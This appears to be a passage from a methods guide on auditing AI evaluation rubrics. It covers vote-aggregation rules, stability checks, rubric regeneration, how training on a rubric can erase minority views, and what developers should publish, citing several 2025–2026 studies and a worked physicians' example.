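*Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) uses edits of this kind to test whether model-written and expert rubrics measure the same things. Each edit makes an answer pass or fail a criterion from one rubric, and the study checks whether the answer's score on the other rubric changes. Edits to answers that had initially failed a model-written criterion were irrelevant to the expert rubric 82% to 87% of the time, compared with 47% to 57% for answers that had initially passed. The direction of the edit matters, so a reviewer should both add the view to an answer that lacks it and remove it from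 one that has it.

This test only works for missing views the reviewer has already thought of. People from the communities that will use the AI are a better source of these views than the reviewer's imagination. A flat score also doesn't prove that anyone on the panel held the view and was overruled. The view may never have come up, although the effect on users is the same.

### Recomputing the result under other rules

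Any conclusion from a rubric depends partly on how the panel combined its votes. An author who kept the votes can recompute the result in minutes under other rules for combining them and report which conclusions still hold.

For the daughter's question, the conclusion "X is better than Y" holds only if a criterion needs between four and seven votes to enter the rubric. X and Y tie at lower thresholds, where the rubric includes both contested criteria, and at higher ones, where it includes neither. "Z is at least as good as every other answer" holds at every threshold, so it is the safer claim to publish.

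In *VABench*, for example, the leader on one criterion depended on the voting rule. The benchmark tests how well language models control a simulated robot, and software checks whether each attempt succeeded. Three people also marked 3,360 recorded attempts by 12 models on nine criteria, with the majority deciding each mark. *VABench* also reports scores on those criteria under a strict rule, which gives credit only if all three annotators do, and a permissive rule, which needs just one.

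The same three models had the highest average scores across the nine criteria under all three voting rules. But the leader changed on the criterion for how carefully a model analyses the scene before the robot touches anything. Under majority voting, Opus-5 led with 77.9%, ahead of GPT-5.6-sol with 74.6%. Under unanimity, GPT-5.6-sol led with 62.5%, so Opus-5 must have lost more than 15 points. A buyer who cared particularly about that skill would choose a different model depending on the voting rule.

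The annotators had also disagreed most on that criterion. They were unanimous on 95.7% of marks overall but only 87.4% for this criterion, which accounted for 424 of the 1,259 split votes, so contested criteria are the ones to recompute first. The votes in *VABench* were on whether a model's behaviour met a criterion, not on whether the criterion belonged in the rubric, but the recomputation works the same way for both.

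An author who has seen the alternatives may be tempted to adopt whichever rule gives the nicest result. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), for example, researchers exploring the marks of three model judges noticed that requiring all three to pass a proof seemed to work best. They predicted that this rule would win outright on 600 proofs they had set aside, but it didn't. A trade-off did hold up, in that unanimity made a "pass" more trustworthy (86.1% of passed proofs were correct, compared with 77.6% under majority voting) but rejected more good proofs. A panel should name its main rule before counting the votes and present the others as checks.

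It also helps to check whether the rubric changes when any one panel member is removed. *STABLEVAL* argues that if even one item depends on a single vote, dropping annotators at random can change the ranking. In the physicians' case, majority inclusion passes this test, since C4 keeps its majority and C5 stays out whoever leaves. The 80% threshold does worse, because if any of the eight physicians who support C3 (avoiding a guess at survival time) leaves, support falls to seven out of nine, or 78%, and the rubric loses the criterion. But majority inclusion is also the rule that excludes the minority, so passing this test doesn't show whether a rubric has lost a view.

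A stable ranking of models can be falsely reassuring for a similar reason. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared two pools of MultiPref raters, screened experts and ordinary crowd workers, with two raters from each pool judging each pair of answers. The two pools ranked the six AI models identically, even though they chose opposite winners in 9.2% of the 2,885 pairs where each pool's two raters agreed with each other.

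Jha calculates that this was partly luck. With ten models spread over the same range of scores, switching pools would have a 0.86 probability of changing at least one model's rank. Even when the ranking holds, training methods that learn from individual comparisons still receive the flipped verdicts. An author who reports that the ranking didn't change should also say how many models were ranked and how often individual verdicts flipped.

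### Writing the rubric a second time

All the checks so far start from the existing list of criteria or the votes on it. A more demanding check is to write the rubric again from scratch and see how much the scores change.

Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues measured this for software repairs in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026). In their system, a language model explores a project's code and writes weighted yes-or-no criteria for fixing a reported problem. A second model marks proposed fixes against those criteria. They generated three rubrics independently for each of 100 tasks. They also had the second model mark 400 fixes five times each without changing the rubric.

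| What they repeated | Typical spread of scores (standard deviation) | Agreement on the order of a task's four fixes (Kendall's tau) |
|---|---|---|
| The judging, with the same rubric | 0.020 | 0.960 |
| The writing of the rubric | 0.081 | 0.732 to 0.750 |

Scores varied about four times as much between regenerated rubrics as between repeated judgments. A fix's score changed by about 0.11 on average when a new rubric replaced the old one. But all three sets of rubrics distinguished working fixes from failing ones about equally well, with an AUC between 0.818 and 0.842. A method of writing rubrics can therefore be sound on average even if how two particular answers compare depends on which draft the developer happened to use.

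One model wrote all the rubrics from the same instructions and the same code, so the variation doesn't come from a difference of values, and we can't use it to estimate how much two panels of experts would differ. The result does show that testing the judge repeatedly, which is easy and common, misses the larger source of variation. That fits Lin's finding that the choice of judge barely affected the marks.

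The author can run a small version of the experiment with a human panel. Each half of the panel writes a rubric for the same few questions without consulting the other, and the author scores the same answers with both rubrics.

A random split will often miss a minority, though. Suppose the ten physicians divide into two groups of five and each group uses majority inclusion. The minority's criterion gets in only if all three dissenters are in the same group, which happens in one split out of six. In the other five, both groups include C4 and leave out C5, so the two rubrics agree and comparing them doesn't reveal the minority's view. The author should also try a split along the line of the dispute, with the seven writing one rubric and the three writing the other. The gap between those two rubrics shows how much the dispute can affect the scores.

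When a vote removes criteria from a rubric, the ranking of systems may change simply because fewer criteria remain. *RubricAtlas* (2026) evaluates AI systems that write research reports, using questions drawn from expert reports. Keeping only the questions from a single expert report changed the top-ranked system on 50% of tasks, while keeping a random subset of the same size changed it on 45%. Most of the effect apparently came from having fewer questions. Before attributing a change in the ranking to a vote, an author should delete the same number of criteria at random, many times, and see how often the ranking changes anyway.

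### What training on the finished rubric does

A rubric that ranks sample answers reasonably well may still push a model in an unwanted direction, because training repeats the same small preference thousands of times. For example, a model's replies might be split evenly between view X and view Y before training, and all express X afterwards. This shift can't be detected from the rubric's own score.

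| Rubric | Average score before training | Average score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Final rubric (C1 to C4) | 0.875 | 1.00 |
| The seven physicians' own | 0.875 | 1.00 |
| The three physicians' own | 0.875 | 0.75 |

Scoring the same replies with each group's rubric shows that they got better for one group by getting worse for the other. A developer who tracks only the final rubric's scores misses this and sees steady improvement. The check takes little extra work, since the developer already has the replies.

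The best experimental evidence on how combining people's judgments affects a trained model comes from ratings, not rubrics. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person read five AI answers to prompts about gender and rated each answer on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, giving 27,375 ratings. The researchers then trained seven small models (1 to 14 billion parameters) on different versions of the data and scored the models' new answers.

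They first varied whose ratings they used. Models trained on women's ratings produced slightly less toxic answers than models trained on men's (a difference of 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1). Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White and Black participants' ratings differed by 0.046. The make-up of a panel can therefore affect the model's behaviour. However, people within each group also disagreed substantially (Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44), so a model trained on "women's ratings" averages over women's differing views.

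Training also lowered toxicity more when the rating scale had more points. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with the full five-point scale, by 0.225 with the same ratings reduced to three points, and by 0.198 with an agree-or-disagree scale.

The most relevant test varied what happened to disagreement.

| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity after training |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
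| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Take the majority's rating | −0.158 |
| Take one rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 1.5 times as much as majority voting and six times as much as requiring full consensus. Its gap over majority voting (0.084) was larger than the gap between women's and men's ratings. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that discarding it weakens training.

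Consensus did poorly at least partly because raters disagreed on about 85% of the answers, so requiring agreement discarded most of the training data. Comparing averaging with majority voting is fairer because both combine an answer's ratings into one, and averaging still did clearly better. But with about three raters per answer and a five-point scale, there was often no majority, and the researchers broke ties at random. That may be why majority voting did hardly better than using one rater's opinion.

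The findings apply only loosely to rubrics. These raters judged finished answers, while a rubric panel chooses the criteria for judging them. The comparison also used direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, whereas developers often train on rubrics with group relative policy optimization. In a separate test that trained for two qualities at once, direct preference optimization lowered toxicity by 0.159 and group relative policy optimization by only 0.020, so the five treatments might rank differently under the second method.

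The study's biggest limitation is that it measured toxicity, which doesn't show whether the model still serves people who were in the minority. A model could become politer while giving everyone the majority's advice. GPT-4o-mini, an old model, scored the answers, and its scores agreed with those of two human experts about 85% of the time on a sample of 50. The study is good evidence that handling disagreement differently changes what a model learns, but it doesn't show whether keeping every rating preserves minority views.

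A developer can run a closer test on a small model before committing to a large one. The developer trains one copy on the final rubric and another on a version that keeps the contested criteria, gives both the same prompts, and scores the replies with each group's own rubric. If the two copies behave alike, the contested criteria may matter less than the panel feared. If they don't, the developer can tell from the scores which group is worse off under the final rubric.

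### What to publish

Outsiders cannot do most of these checks unless the developer publishes more than the list of criteria. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) provides 45 questions for documenting evaluations that use a language model as the judge. Its five cards cover the context, the criteria, the trial phase, the judge and the evaluation of the judge's scores. The table lists the questions most relevant to lost views, with answers that the physicians' developer might give.

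| Question, paraphrased | An answer for the daughter's rubric |
|---|---|
| How did you select the criteria? | Ten physicians voted, and a criterion needed six votes |
| What do the criteria miss? | Any credit for telling the family first, which three physicians wanted |
| Whose values do the criteria embed? | Those of seven physicians who would ask the father first; no patients or relatives voted |
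| Did you change the criteria after trying out the judge? | Yes, we reworded C4; both versions and the names of those who approved the change are attached |
| Do you present results that you haven't aggregated? | The rubric keeps four of four preferences for the seven physicians and one of four for the other three |
| How will you maintain the evaluation? | We will repeat the audit before launching in another country |

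The questions about what the criteria miss and whose values they embed are the most useful here, because an honest answer would show which views the rubric has lost. But they are easy to answer vaguely. None of the 45 questions asks for the rejected criteria or the votes, so a developer could write "the criteria may not reflect all cultural perspectives" and never mention C5. Chehbouni and colleagues drew the questions from earlier research on measurement and documentation, and did not test whether answering the questions improves an evaluation.

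Along with the cards, the rubric and the decision log, the developer should therefore publish the rejected criteria, each panel member's votes and weights (under a code instead of a name), and the sample answers with everyone's marks. Totals aren't enough for checks like these. Jha, for example, had to exclude HelpSteer2 from his comparison of rater pools because that dataset contains only combined scores.

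The developer should also describe the pool the panel came from, since a rubric may look well supported by one pool and not by another. With a panel of ten, a member's code combined with their specialty, hospital and age may identify them, so it is safer to publish those details as totals for each group.

Readers of any accuracy claim also need to know who settled the reference marks. Liu and colleagues report that their scoring model matched the human marks on 310 of 330 criteria. They also disclose that one of the paper's authors resolved disagreements in those marks after review, so the figure does not measure blinded agreement between two people. Without this one-sentence disclosure, a reader would probably think the result was stronger than it is.

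An audit applies to a single version of a rubric. Splitting a criterion, adding a fact to the prompt or replacing the judge can change which answers score well. The developer should therefore keep the sample answers and the panel's scores, and rerun the comparison after every such change.
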